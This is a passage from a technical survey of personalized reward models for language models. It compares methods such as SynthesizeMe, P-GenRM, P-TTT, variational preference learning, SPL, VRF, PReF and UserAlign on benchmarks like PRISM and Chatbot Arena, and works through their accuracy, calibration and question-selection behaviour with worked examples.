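Singh and colleagues also report 82.8% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on pooled preferences. No other method in this section scores above 68.1% there. The paper describes the experiment in one paragraph and doesn't explain how the comparisons in the prompt were separated from those in the test. Comparisons made from the same set of PRISM responses can share a winner, so if one is in the prompt and another is in the test, the model can find the answer by matching text.

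### Writing down reasons before scoring

Comparisons in a prompt show which answer Ruth chose but not why. Some methods have a language model write down possible reasons first. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) does this without fine-tuning. The model guesses which response the user chose and explains its guess, and the method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses. It tries ten random sets of comparisons and keeps the explanations that best predict some of the user's other choices. From these it writes a persona, such as someone who values accurate and well-structured answers, and selects the most useful comparisons to include as examples.

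The check on other choices is sensible but weak for users with few comparisons. If only three comparisons are available for the check, a useless set of explanations has a 12.5% chance of predicting all three, and the best of ten independent useless sets would get a perfect score 74% of the time.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM users, after removing questions that left little room for personal taste and pairs on which language-model judges mostly agreed. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 57% to 62%. The gain seems to come from the examples, since examples alone also gave 62%, while a persona alone gave 54%.

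The personas were rather generic. When GPT-4o-mini compared them with what PRISM participants had said they wanted, it rated 56% of the 70-billion-parameter model's personas a strong match for the right person and about 46% a strong match for a random participant.

A shared reward model fine-tuned on comparisons from the same two datasets was more accurate than any of these prompts, scoring 71% on Chatbot Arena and 64% on PRISM. Adding the personas to it raised or lowered accuracy by about a point or less, well within the margin of error. GPO was also less accurate than the shared model in these tests, scoring 55–56% on PRISM.

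*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reason in this way. Given three of the user's comparisons and a new question, the model writes a persona suited to the situation, turns it into weighted criteria, and uses them to score each response. For the same user, it can therefore give a response credit for depth in a philosophical discussion and for concrete song titles in a request for music. The model first learns from examples written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for giving a higher score to the response the user chose and for using criteria that match the user's stated preferences. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model in a similar way, using samples of the user's writing instead of comparisons.

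P-GenRM with eight billion parameters scored 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a shared model of the same size. Without reinforcement learning, when it had learned only from o3's examples, P-GenRM scored 66.8% on Chatbot Arena, no better than the shared model.

Accuracy rose further, to 75.9% and 68.1%, when the researchers averaged 16 scores based on the user's own comparisons and added the average of eight scores based on similar users' comparisons. Using only similar users' comparisons gave 66.9% and 57.7%, so these can supplement a person's own answers but can't replace them.

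### Are three comparisons enough?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also trained P-GenRM with different numbers of comparisons per user and tested each version on Chatbot Arena:

| Comparisons | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 64.6% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 72.5% | 1.6 |

With one or two comparisons, P-GenRM scores below the shared model's 67.2%. The P-GenRM paper attributes the jump at three comparisons to three being the minimum needed to see whether a user's choices are consistent, and it uses three everywhere else.

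The plateau is weak evidence that three comparisons are enough. A noise ceiling can't explain it, because averaging more scores raised accuracy to 75.9% with the same three comparisons. The way information accumulates doesn't explain it either. Under the shrinkage formula, with the spread of tastes assumed earlier, the weight on a user's own data rises only from 0.11 with two comparisons to 0.16 with three and 0.20 with four, so accuracy should rise slowly and steadily rather than jump eight points and then level off.

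A simpler possibility is that the model acts somewhat like a majority vote. A fourth answer can turn a two-to-one majority into a tie but can't reverse it. If Ruth favors shorter responses 80% of the time and a coin flip breaks ties, the majority matches her preference 80% of the time with one or two answers, 90% with three or four, and 94% with five. So accuracy could stall at four answers and rise again at five. Majority voting would also produce no gain from one answer to two. The observed gain there is 4.8 points, but that is only 1.4 standard errors, which is consistent with no gain.

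Results from other methods also suggest that more comparisons would help. SynthesizeMe gained about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena for each extra comparison, up to 15. FSPO's win rate rose by more than ten points when the number of comparisons increased from four to eight, although its users were simulated.

### Reversing the labels in the prompt

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that reward models often fail to use the labels in their prompts. They trained models with half a billion and one billion parameters on four comparisons from each simulated user. Then they swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some of those comparisons without changing the responses. They kept only the cases where the new labels implied the opposite answer to the test question, so a model that had answered correctly before the swap should change its answer every time. The in-context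 models changed their answers only 14% of the time.

The models made some use of the prompt. On simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty, the larger model correctly predicted 99.8% of its training labels with the user's comparisons in the prompt and 49.6% without them. It scored 51.9% on new questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions appear in the prompt. A particular set of earlier questions could signal which memorized answer to give. Telling the smaller model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help.

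Their alternative, P-TTT, writes the labels into the model's weights. For each comparison, let k⁺ and k⁻ be the internal activations at the end of the chosen and rejected responses, and let v be a vector derived from the layer that outputs the reward. The method changes a weight matrix W in several layers of the model:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

In a simplified model with one such layer, a new response with activation k then gains a reward proportional to

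$$\sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-) \cdot k$$

so responses gain if they resemble what the user chose and lose if they resemble what the user rejected. Reversing every label reverses this adjustment exactly. The final prediction may still stay the same, because the shared part of the reward doesn't reverse. If the shared part favors response A by 3 and the personal adjustment favors it by 1, reversing the labels only reduces A's lead from 4 to 2. In the label-swapping test, P-TTT changed its answer 78% of the time.

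The held-out accuracies below are for the one-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| MRM | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

P-TTT (preference-aligned test-time training) is closer to MAML than its name suggests. It updates a user's weights with one gradient step per comparison, and training improves the predictions made after those updates. MRM, the other gradient method in the table, also clearly beats the prompt in two of the three tests.

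But updating weights isn't enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues updated the smaller model's weights using next-word prediction instead of the preference labels, accuracy with two kinds of user fell from 75.4% to 50.1%. Adaptation seems to depend on a direct route from the labels to the reward, which a better-trained in-context model might also learn. P-GenRM, which is eight times larger and trained to reason, does gain from comparisons in its prompt, although nobody has run the label-swapping test on it.

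The comparison may also be unfair to older methods. Variational preference learning scored 50% here with two kinds of user, while Poddar and colleagues measured it at 75% on their version of the task. All the users were simulated, and in the first two tests the same kinds of user appeared in training and testing, so the model never had to adapt to an unfamiliar taste.

### Where adaptation fails

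A meta-learned model adapts less well to users who differ from those it trained on. Suppose the average training user has a weight of 1 on shortness, and Ruth's weight is −2 because she likes long answers. With the variance between users assumed earlier, ten comparisons would move the model's expected estimate of her weight only from 1 to about −0.15. At that estimate, the model would predict a 46% chance that she picks the shorter response, when the true chance is 12%. FSPO showed a milder version of this problem in its movie-review task, which trained on users who wanted reviews to be concise, verbose, positive or negative. With eight comparisons, its win rate was 80% for those users and 74% for new users who wanted combinations, such as concise and negative.

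Simulated users can also be too consistent, which makes a model trained on them overconfident about real people. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user with opposite tastes, and a new user gives two answers typical of the first kind and one typical of the second. A model trained on users with a 3% flip rate would learn to estimate a 97% chance that the user belongs to the first kind. If real users have a flip rate of 20%, the correct figure is only 80%.

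Inconsistent answers also limit how many kinds of user a few comparisons can tell apart. Singh and colleagues point out that N comparisons can distinguish up to 2^N kinds. If users make no mistakes, eight comparisons can therefore distinguish up to 256. If each answer has a 15% chance of being flipped, eight answers carry at most 3.1 bits of information, enough to distinguish about nine kinds. Randomly flipping some simulated labels during training would be an easy way to teach the model to be more realistically cautious.

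The inner step can also overfit. In the earlier example with α = 2, one mistaken choice moves the weight to the wrong side of zero. Evaluating the adapted weights on the query set discourages this, because weights that fit the support set too closely will predict the user's other choices badly. MRM also limits overfitting by changing only two weights. When Cai and colleagues fitted those weights separately for each user instead of learning a starting point, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below that of the shared model.

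Using a query set doesn't stop a model from memorizing the query answers. Wang and colleagues' in-context models probably did this, since they were almost perfect on the training questions and close to chance on new ones. Detecting this memorization requires testing the model on new questions from the training users, and finding out whether it can adapt to someone like Ruth requires testing it on new users as well.

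## Variational preference learning

A model that adapts to Ruth's ten comparisons should also keep track of how little they reveal. Bayesian inference does both, as a simple case shows. Suppose half of all users prefer shorter responses, half prefer longer ones, and everyone answers in line with their preference 80% of the time. A new user picks the shorter response four times out of five. Each of those four answers multiplies the odds that the user prefers shorter responses by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the other answer divides them by 4. The odds are now 4³, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. The probability that the user picks the shorter response next time is an average over both types of user, 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2, or 79%.

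Ruth picked the shorter response eight times out of ten, which gives odds of 4,096 to 1 and a prediction of 80%. The earlier shrinkage calculation gave only 61% from the same ten answers. The results differ because the first calculation allows only two tastes, both strong, so a few answers are enough to tell which one Ruth has, while the shrinkage calculation allows tastes to vary continuously around indifference, so ten answers still leave hers very uncertain.

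### From two types to a learned encoder

Real users don't come in two known types. A more flexible model describes each user by a latent variable z, a list of numbers that stands for their tastes, and makes the reward depend on it. A prior p(z) describes how tastes vary across people. Given a user's comparisons C, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(z \mid C) = \frac{p(z)\prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid z)}{\int p(z')\prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid z')\,dz'}$$

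With two types, the denominator is a sum of two terms. If z has 512 numbers, the denominator is an integral over all of them, and even a coarse grid with ten values for each has 10⁵¹² points. Variational inference avoids this integral by training a second network, the encoder, to approximate the posterior. The encoder takes the user's comparisons C and outputs a Gaussian distribution q(z | C), with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in z. Training the encoder takes a lot of compute, but each new user then needs only one pass through it.

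An earlier method represented disagreement between users without identifying who held which preference. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell have the reward model output a range of possible rewards for each response. A response that half the users love and half hate gets a wide range. Treating a wide range as a reason for caution made the model much less likely to favor responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

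They also show that an ordinary shared reward model implicitly ranks responses by Borda count, their average win rate against the alternatives. If 60% of users rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, most users prefer A to B. But B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A only 60%, so the shared model puts B first. A distributional model would show that users disagree about A, but it would still give Ruth the same prediction as everyone else.

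Variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, adds the encoder. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding. For each comparison, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses into one vector. An attention layer uses these vectors to compute μ and σ. The system draws z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and feeds z into the reward model along with the embedding of any new response. Training requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person is.

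Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues object in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) that the encoder needs a fixed number of comparisons. That seems true of the simpler encoder Poddar and colleagues used for robot tasks. But the attention layer in the language-model version can take any number, and in one test it received two to eight.

### The two terms of the objective

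For each comparison, VPL maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\left[\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

With β = 1, an objective of this form is a lower bound on the log probability of the observed choices, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, averaged over draws of z. It increases when the encoder puts information in z that helps predict the user's choices.

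The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution inferred for this user is from the prior. If the prior is a standard Gaussian, each number in z contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right)$$

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2.3 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. The penalty discourages the encoder from giving every training user a precise, isolated position. An encoder that did so would memorize those users, and the positions between them, where Ruth may fall, would not represent sensible preferences.

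Using z can improve predictions, but it also increases the penalty. In the two-type example, knowing a user's type raises the average log probability of an answer from −0.69 to −0.50, a gain of 0.19. A penalty of 2.3 therefore outweighs the gain unless the same z helps to predict about 12 answers. The language-model version of VPL applies the whole penalty to a single comparison. Ignoring z would then be optimal at β = 1, because z can't improve one prediction by more than the information it carries about the user, and the average penalty is at least as large as that information.

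In practice, β has to be tiny. Poddar and colleagues used 0.0001 on one dataset and zero on UltraFeedback-P. Setting β to zero makes the model easier to train, but then nothing in the objective keeps σ from shrinking. Random variation in z mostly makes predictions worse, so training tends to reduce σ, and the variance no longer represents uncertainty about the user.

### Putting users' rewards on one scale

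VPL also has to handle reward scales that differ greatly between users. If Ruth always prefers shorter responses, a reward gap of 5 gives her choices a probability of 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The loss is nearly the same for both, so her scale is partly an accident of training. The scale doesn't affect held-out accuracy, but it matters when a system trains one policy for all users, because those with large rewards dominate the training.

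Poddar and colleagues replace the reward with the average probability that a response beats M others:

$$\tilde r(A, z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(A \succ B_j \mid z)$$

Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for one user and 0, 10 and 20 for another, a range ten times as wide. If we compare each response with all three, including itself, the new rewards run from 0.30 to 0.70 for the first user and from 0.17 to 0.83 for the second, a range only 1.6 times as wide. The drawback is that the new reward depends on which alternatives are in the set. In simulated control tasks, such as steering a robot to a place the user prefers, this rescaling raised success rates. Poddar and colleagues did not train a language model on these rewards.

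### The original results

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL only on simulated users. The table gives held-out accuracy with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| Test | Shared model | Distributional model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

In Pets, two types of user agree that birds are best and rabbits worst but disagree about cats and dogs. With Llama 2, a larger model, VPL scored 76.4% on the two-type version of UltraFeedback-P. When all users had the same preferences, VPL scored about the same as the shared model (77.2% against 77.0%).

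The two-type test made users easy to identify because its dataset contains only pairs on which the two types disagree, so a single answer revealed a user's type. Poddar and colleagues also drew each user's questions from a fixed pool of 100, or only 16 for Llama 2, so the encoder could memorize what each answer implied. Like CoPL, VPL in this form suits a fixed questionnaire better than Ruth's own chats.

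After training, the researchers tested robustness by flipping some of the labels given to the encoder. VPL still beat the shared model with 25% of labels flipped, and it did better when the encoder had more comparisons. More comparisons should help because if each answer points to the right type 75% of the time, the majority of eight answers is right 93% of the time, with ties broken by a coin flip, while two answers are right only 75% of the time. With half of the labels flipped, the answers carry no information, and VPL matched the shared model. But because the training labels contained no flips, VPL's predicted probabilities are probably too extreme for inconsistent users, as with other models trained on overly consistent simulated users.

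### When the latent variable goes unused

VPL can fail through posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every user and the reward model ignores z, reverting to a shared reward model. Kim and Kim (2026) detect this collapse in three ways in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

One check for collapse is to count active units, the numbers in z whose mean μ has a variance across users above a small threshold (0.005 in their tests). Another is to replace the inferred z with random noise from the prior. If the predictions stay equally good, the inferred z was useless. They also reverse every label in a user's comparisons, much as Wang and colleagues did with in-context models. A collapsed encoder gives the same output before and after the reversal.

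On the four-type version of UltraFeedback-P, VPL had no active units at any of three settings of β, with either of two Llama 3 models. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as the shared model's. Kalra and colleagues also observed collapse in simulated control tasks with long sequences of actions.

The usual explanation is that the KL penalty outweighs the benefit of using z. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues this for federated learning, where data stay on users' devices. The total benefit grows with the number of comparisons that share a z, while the penalty doesn't, so collapse is more likely when data are scarce. The method replaces the standard Gaussian prior with a mixture of the distributions inferred on other devices, which lowers the penalty for resembling an existing group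 of users, and adds a loss that pushes groups apart. This separated users in the latent space. But as the equations are written, z adds a fixed amount to the score of option A or B whatever the responses contain, so it is unclear how z would represent a taste.

The penalty can hardly explain Kim and Kim's results on its own. They set β between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. At the middle setting, even a penalty of 2.3 on each of the 1,024 numbers in z would add only 0.007 to the loss per comparison. And with two types of user, VPL collapsed completely at the smallest β but not at the larger ones.

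A more likely cause is the order in which the networks learn. Early in training, z is mostly noise, while the response embeddings already predict more than half of the choices, so the reward model learns to rely on the embeddings and ignore z. The encoder then gets almost no training signal about users' tastes, and even a weak penalty can pull its output to the prior. Kim and Kim similarly suggest that the reward model can do well without z and that the encoder has difficulty compressing varied, noisy text.

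Active units don't guarantee personalization either. With two types of user and the middle setting of β, around 90% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy with the two Llama models was only 62.4% and 62.7%, compared with 62.3% and 62.6% for shared models. The encoder may have recorded which questions a user had answered, or some other detail unrelated to their preferences.

### The mirrored user

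Kim and Kim noticed that when VPL did work, reversing a user's answers flipped the sign of μ and left the variance alone. Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave this way. For each user it creates a mirrored user who made the opposite choice in every comparison, and it adds this loss:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\right) + \frac{\eta}{2}\left(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\right)$$

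Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and η is 0.1. If the encoder does not use the labels, μ and μ_swap are identical and the first part is 1. If μ and μ_swap point in opposite directions, the first part is 0. The second part is 0 when ℓ points in the same direction for both users. Because the cosine does not depend on length, a very short μ that barely affects the reward can still minimize this loss.

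SPL therefore also changes how the latent variable is built and used. The encoder produces an additional vector for the user and another for the mirrored user. Reversing the labels flips the sign of half their difference, c_d, but leaves half their sum, c_s, unchanged. Two reversible steps, which together form a normalizing flow, then turn the Gaussian into a more complicated distribution by using c_d to shift z and c_s to stretch it. Finally, the reward model uses z to rescale and shift the response's embedding, so z directly affects the score.

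With four types of user, SPL reached 61.6% accuracy with the smaller Llama model and 62.2% with the larger one, and at least 77% of its units were active at every setting of β. The mirrored-user loss mattered more with the smaller model, where removing it cut accuracy to 58.5%. With the larger model, the flow and the new use of z reached 62.1% without the loss, while the loss alone still led to collapse and an accuracy of 57.2%.

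SPL was also robust to label noise. When Kim and Kim flipped 25% of the labels, the smaller model's accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 61.4%. The test labels must have been clean, because flipping a quarter of them as well would have lowered the measured accuracy to about 56%. Accuracy fell further when labels were scarce. With only two to four comparisons per user, SPL scored 58.1% and the shared model 56.9%, so most of the gain from personalization disappeared.

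The mirrored user is used only for training and may not resemble any real person. If Ruth prefers a correct recipe to a dangerous one, her mirrored user prefers the dangerous one. SPL therefore reserves half of its latent space for people who reject even the preferences everyone else shares.

### Why the two papers' baselines differ

On UltraFeedback-P with two types of user, Poddar and colleagues' shared model scores 50% and Kim and Kim's scores 62%. The gap comes from how each team built its dataset. Poddar and colleagues' two-type version contains only pairs on which the types disagree, about 4,000 per type, and their four-type version has about 7,500 per type. Kim and Kim's two versions both have exactly 27,818 training examples and 3,021 test examples per type. Removing the pairs on which the types agree would almost certainly have left different numbers in the two versions, so Kim and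 Kim seem to have kept them.

Choi and colleagues tested a shared model and VPL on a mixture of agreed and disputed pairs. The shared model was right on about 75% of agreed pairs and half of disputed ones, so its overall accuracy of 61.8% implies that about half of the pairs were disputed. Kim and Kim's shared models score almost the same.

The table compares the three sets of results, using GPT-2 for the original, Gemma 2B for Choi and colleagues, and the smaller Llama model for Kim and Kim. The last column shows results with a separate reward model for each user type, when the user's true type is given.

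| Types | Experiment | Shared model | VPL | SPL | Type known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Poddar and colleagues | 49.8% | 74.8% | – | – |
| Two | Choi and colleagues | 61.8% | 61.1% | – | 64.5% |
| Two | Kim and Kim | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | – |
| Four | Poddar and colleagues | 53.5% | 61.5% | – | – |
| Four | Choi and colleagues | 56.2% | 56.0% | – | 61.5% |
| Four | Kim and Kim | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | – |

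Differences in the data may also explain much of VPL's drop from 75% to about 62% with two types. On Choi and colleagues' version, even a model given the user's type reaches only 64.5%. If that model matched the shared model's accuracy on pairs where the two types agree, it was right on only about 55% of disputed pairs. GPT-2's 75% on disputed pairs alone is odd unless the original pairs were much easier. They may have been, because Poddar and colleagues also removed pairs that tied under a user's scoring rule.

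But the data don't explain why VPL gained nothing over a shared model in the later tests. With four types, knowing the type added five points and SPL gained almost as much, but VPL gained none. In Wang and colleagues' test, VPL scored 50% and the shared model 49.9%. The shared model's score suggests that all the pairs were disputed, so VPL had room to improve there too.

Poddar and colleagues set β to zero on this dataset, while Kim and Kim always used a small positive value. VPL might have avoided collapse with its original setting, but this remains untested. It might not have gained much anyway, since it also failed to beat the shared model when its units were active.

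### Carrying uncertainty into the prediction

Variational reward factorization (VRF), the method of Lee and colleagues introduced earlier, combines an encoder like VPL's with a small set of shared basis reward functions. Its encoder turns each comparison i into its own Gaussian, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and multiplies these together to describe the user:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_u^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu_u = \sigma_u^2 \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

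More comparisons therefore give the user a smaller variance, and comparisons with a small variance count for more. But contradictions between comparisons don't affect the user's variance. Two comparisons with variances of 1 give the user a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, whether their means are 1 and 1 or 3 and −1. The encoder processes each comparison separately, so it can't raise σᵢ when an answer conflicts with the others. In the two-type example, by contrast, five answers split 5–0 give odds of 1,024 to 1, and a 3–2 split gives only 4 to 1.

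Each basis function also has a Gaussian in the same space. VRF gives the user more weight on the basis functions whose Gaussians are closest to the user's, comparing both means and standard deviations. The weighted average of the basis functions' reward gaps is m, and their variance around that average is s². The predicted chance that the user picks the first response is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

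where σ( ) is the logistic function. This is the correction towards 50% described earlier. Dividing m by a positive number can't change its sign, so the correction never changes which response the model favors. It can improve accuracy only through training, where it reduces the influence of pairs on which the basis functions disagree. That influence seems to matter. Training with the ordinary loss instead lowered accuracy for new PRISM users from 61.6% to 58.1%.

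The table gives held-out accuracy for new users. All the methods use the same language model with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Data | Shared model | VPL | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting (simulated) | 90.5% | 86.9% | 95.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user (hired labelers) | 60.4% | 56.7% | 62.4% |
| PRISM (real people) | 60.2% | 58.8% | 61.6% |

VPL scores below the shared model on all three datasets. VRF gains 4.6 points for simulated users but only 1.4 points for PRISM participants, where each method's results varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points between runs.

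On PRISM, VRF's lead over PAL, the next-best method in that test, was largest when each new user supplied only one comparison, reaching 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's ability to infer preferences from minimal history. But one comparison reveals very little about a person, and the shrinkage formula would give it a weight of only 6%. Much of the lead probably comes from better predictions for users in general.

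### Is the uncertainty accurate?

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that users pick the favored response in 70% of the cases where the model predicts 70%. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins, here ten, and averages the gap between the predicted and actual rates. Lee and colleagues measured it for existing and new users combined:

| Data | Shared model | VRF |
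|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting (simulated) | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training user (hired labelers) | 13.5 points | 7.6 points |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user (hired labelers) | 11.6 points | 12.2 points |
| PRISM (real people) | 8.4 points | 2.7 points |

The PRISM result is the most relevant to Ruth, because those users supplied nine or ten comparisons on average. The error of 2.7 points is small, but it pools users with different numbers of comparisons, which could hide opposite errors. Suppose the model predicts 70% for two equally large groups. If the true rate is 62% for users with three comparisons and 78% for users with 15, the errors cancel and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

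The improvement also doesn't show that VRF identifies the users whose preferences it models poorly. Reward models are often overconfident for all users, and dividing all of a shared model's rewards by one well-chosen constant would correct much of this overconfidence without any information about individuals. Lee and colleagues don't report a comparison with a shared model rescaled in this way.

σ_u may have errors that depend on the number of comparisons. Under the assumptions behind the shrinkage formula, the standard deviation of a user's weight is 0.50 before any answers, 0.46 after three and 0.39 after ten. It falls by only 15% between three and ten answers because most of the knowledge about the user still comes from the prior. VRF's formula for σ_u does not include a prior, so σ_u would fall by 45% over the same range if every comparison had the same variance. This difference only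 suggests a problem, because the encoder may learn to compensate and σ_u measures uncertainty in a learned space rather than in one weight.

There is even less evidence that VPL's uncertainty estimates are accurate. VPL's training on UltraFeedback-P included no penalty to keep the variance meaningful, and Poddar and colleagues did not measure calibration. They used the variance to choose informative questions in a simulated control task, but a variance can rank questions usefully even if its magnitude is wrong.

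PRISM contains enough data to test calibration directly. Lee and colleagues' experiment has 623 new users with about nine held-out comparisons each, roughly 5,700 in total. Researchers could give the model three, five and then nine of each user's comparisons and measure calibration each time. About 500 held-out comparisons with predictions near 70% would be enough to estimate the true rate with a standard error of about two percentage points.

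## Choosing questions and using unlabelled responses

A system that estimates its uncertainty about Ruth's preferences can use that estimate to choose its next question. Her ten comparisons were all about cooking, and the system learned mainly about her preferred length. Ten better-chosen pairs could also have covered tone, level of detail and other topics, such as her tax return.

### How much one answer reveals

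We can measure uncertainty about a user in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The expected information gain of a question is the number of bits its answer removes on average. If the system thinks Ruth belongs to type k with probability πₖ, the gain is

$$H(\text{answer}) - \sum_k \pi_k\, H(\text{answer} \mid k)$$

where H is the entropy in bits. The first term is how unpredictable her answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would be if the system knew her type.

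In the earlier example, two types are equally common, one preferring shorter responses and the other longer ones, and answers are 80% reliable. Ruth is equally likely to pick either response, so the first term is 1 bit. Knowing her type would still leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about her answer, because people of either type sometimes pick the response they don't prefer. One answer therefore gives 0.28 bits of information about her type.

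If both types pick the same response 80% of the time, both terms are 0.72 and the answer gives no information. It also gives none if both types choose by coin flip, even though the answer is then as unpredictable as it can be. Asking about whichever pair the system finds hardest to predict can therefore waste questions on pairs that Ruth doesn't care about.

Telling 16 equally likely types apart means removing 4 bits of uncertainty. If answers are 80% reliable, each answer to a two-way comparison yields at most 0.28 bits, so identifying the type takes at least 4/0.278 = 14.4 answers on average, or about 15. Four would be enough if users never contradicted themselves. Answers also yield less as the system becomes surer of the type. In the two-type example, the system is 80% sure after the first answer, so an equally good second question yields only 0.18 bits.

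### Picking pairs under uncertainty

For VPL, Poddar and colleagues choose the questions whose answers should reveal most about the user's latent variable. The system draws candidate sets of questions from its training data and computes what the encoder would infer from the possible answers. It then asks the set with the highest expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the set's answers and the latent variable. In simulated control tasks, this method gave the same performance with half as many questions.

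To simplify the calculation, the method treats every pattern of answers as equally likely. It may therefore overrate a question that everyone answers the same way, if the answer nobody gives would greatly change the encoder's output. The method has no explicit flip rate, so its tolerance of wrong answers depends on what the encoder learned in training. The system picks all the questions in advance, so a wrong early answer can't make later questions worse, and the remaining answers can outweigh it.

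PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, picks one pair at a time. Let d be the list of gaps between two responses on its basis reward functions. The system keeps a matrix that sums up what the earlier comparisons revealed:

$$M = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top$$

where λ is the penalty on large weights and pᵢ is the predicted chance of picking the first response in comparison i. It then asks about the pair with the largest dᵀM⁻¹d, which is roughly the variance of the predicted reward gap.

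Suppose the two functions score brevity and warmth, λ is 1, and Ruth has made four comparisons, each with a gap of 2 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If each pᵢ is 0.8, the variance of her brevity weight falls from 1 to 0.28 and the variance of her warmth weight stays at 1. A new pair with a gap of 2 only on brevity has a variance of 1.1, and one with a gap of 2 only on warmth has a variance of 4, so the system asks Ruth about the second pair. One weakness is that a larger gap always increases the variance, so the rule can favor pairs with an obvious answer.

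PReF assumes Bradley–Terry noise. A wrong early answer moves the weights in the wrong direction, but later answers can correct them. However, M measures which pairs Ruth has judged, not whether her answers agree, so contradictions don't noticeably increase the system's estimated uncertainty. The method is designed for 10 to 20 questions. With the simulated users described earlier, most of the benefit came in the first ten.

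### Eliminating responses one by one

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, set a narrower goal, which is to find the best response to one prompt. Their method, UserAlign, starts with a fixed pool of, for example, 20 dinner suggestions. It represents each one by an embedding of 64 numbers and assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of them. It then repeats four steps:

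1. Find the weights that best fit the answers so far, and take the response they score highest as the favorite.
2. Rule out all weights that contradict any of the user's answers.
3. Among the remaining weights, find the response that could beat the favorite by the largest margin, and ask the user to compare the two.
4. Stop when no response could beat the favorite by more than a chosen threshold.

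The second step assumes that every answer is free of noise. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for short sessions on one task, where people usually know what they want. The assumption greatly reduces the number of questions needed. With simulated users and a threshold of zero, UserAlign stopped after 19 questions on average, and its dinner suggestion beat the model's default answer 99% of the time. A version that allowed for Bradley–Terry noise reached the limit of 199 questions without stopping, and its suggestions beat the default 85% of the time.

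Nineteen is also the number of comparisons in a knockout among 20 responses, probably not by coincidence. With 64 weights and only 20 responses, the weights can be set to produce any ranking, so each answer rules out little more than the losing response. But UserAlign can do well before the knockout ends. With a pool of 1,000 suggestions, it had a win rate of 97% after 20 questions.

One wrong answer can therefore eliminate Ruth's true favorite response. If her favorite has to win ten comparisons, it has a 60% chance of surviving at a flip rate of 0.05 and a 20% chance at 0.15. The response that replaces it may be almost as good, though, because people make more mistakes on close pairs.

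UserAlign detects a mistake only if the answers contradict each other, for example if Ruth prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No weights then fit all the answers, so UserAlign uses the ones that fit best. By definition, nothing beats the favorite under those weights, so it stops asking questions, even though the contradiction is a reason to ask more. If it has to ask a fixed number of questions, it instead compares the favorite with random alternatives.

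### A fixed questionnaire or adaptive questions

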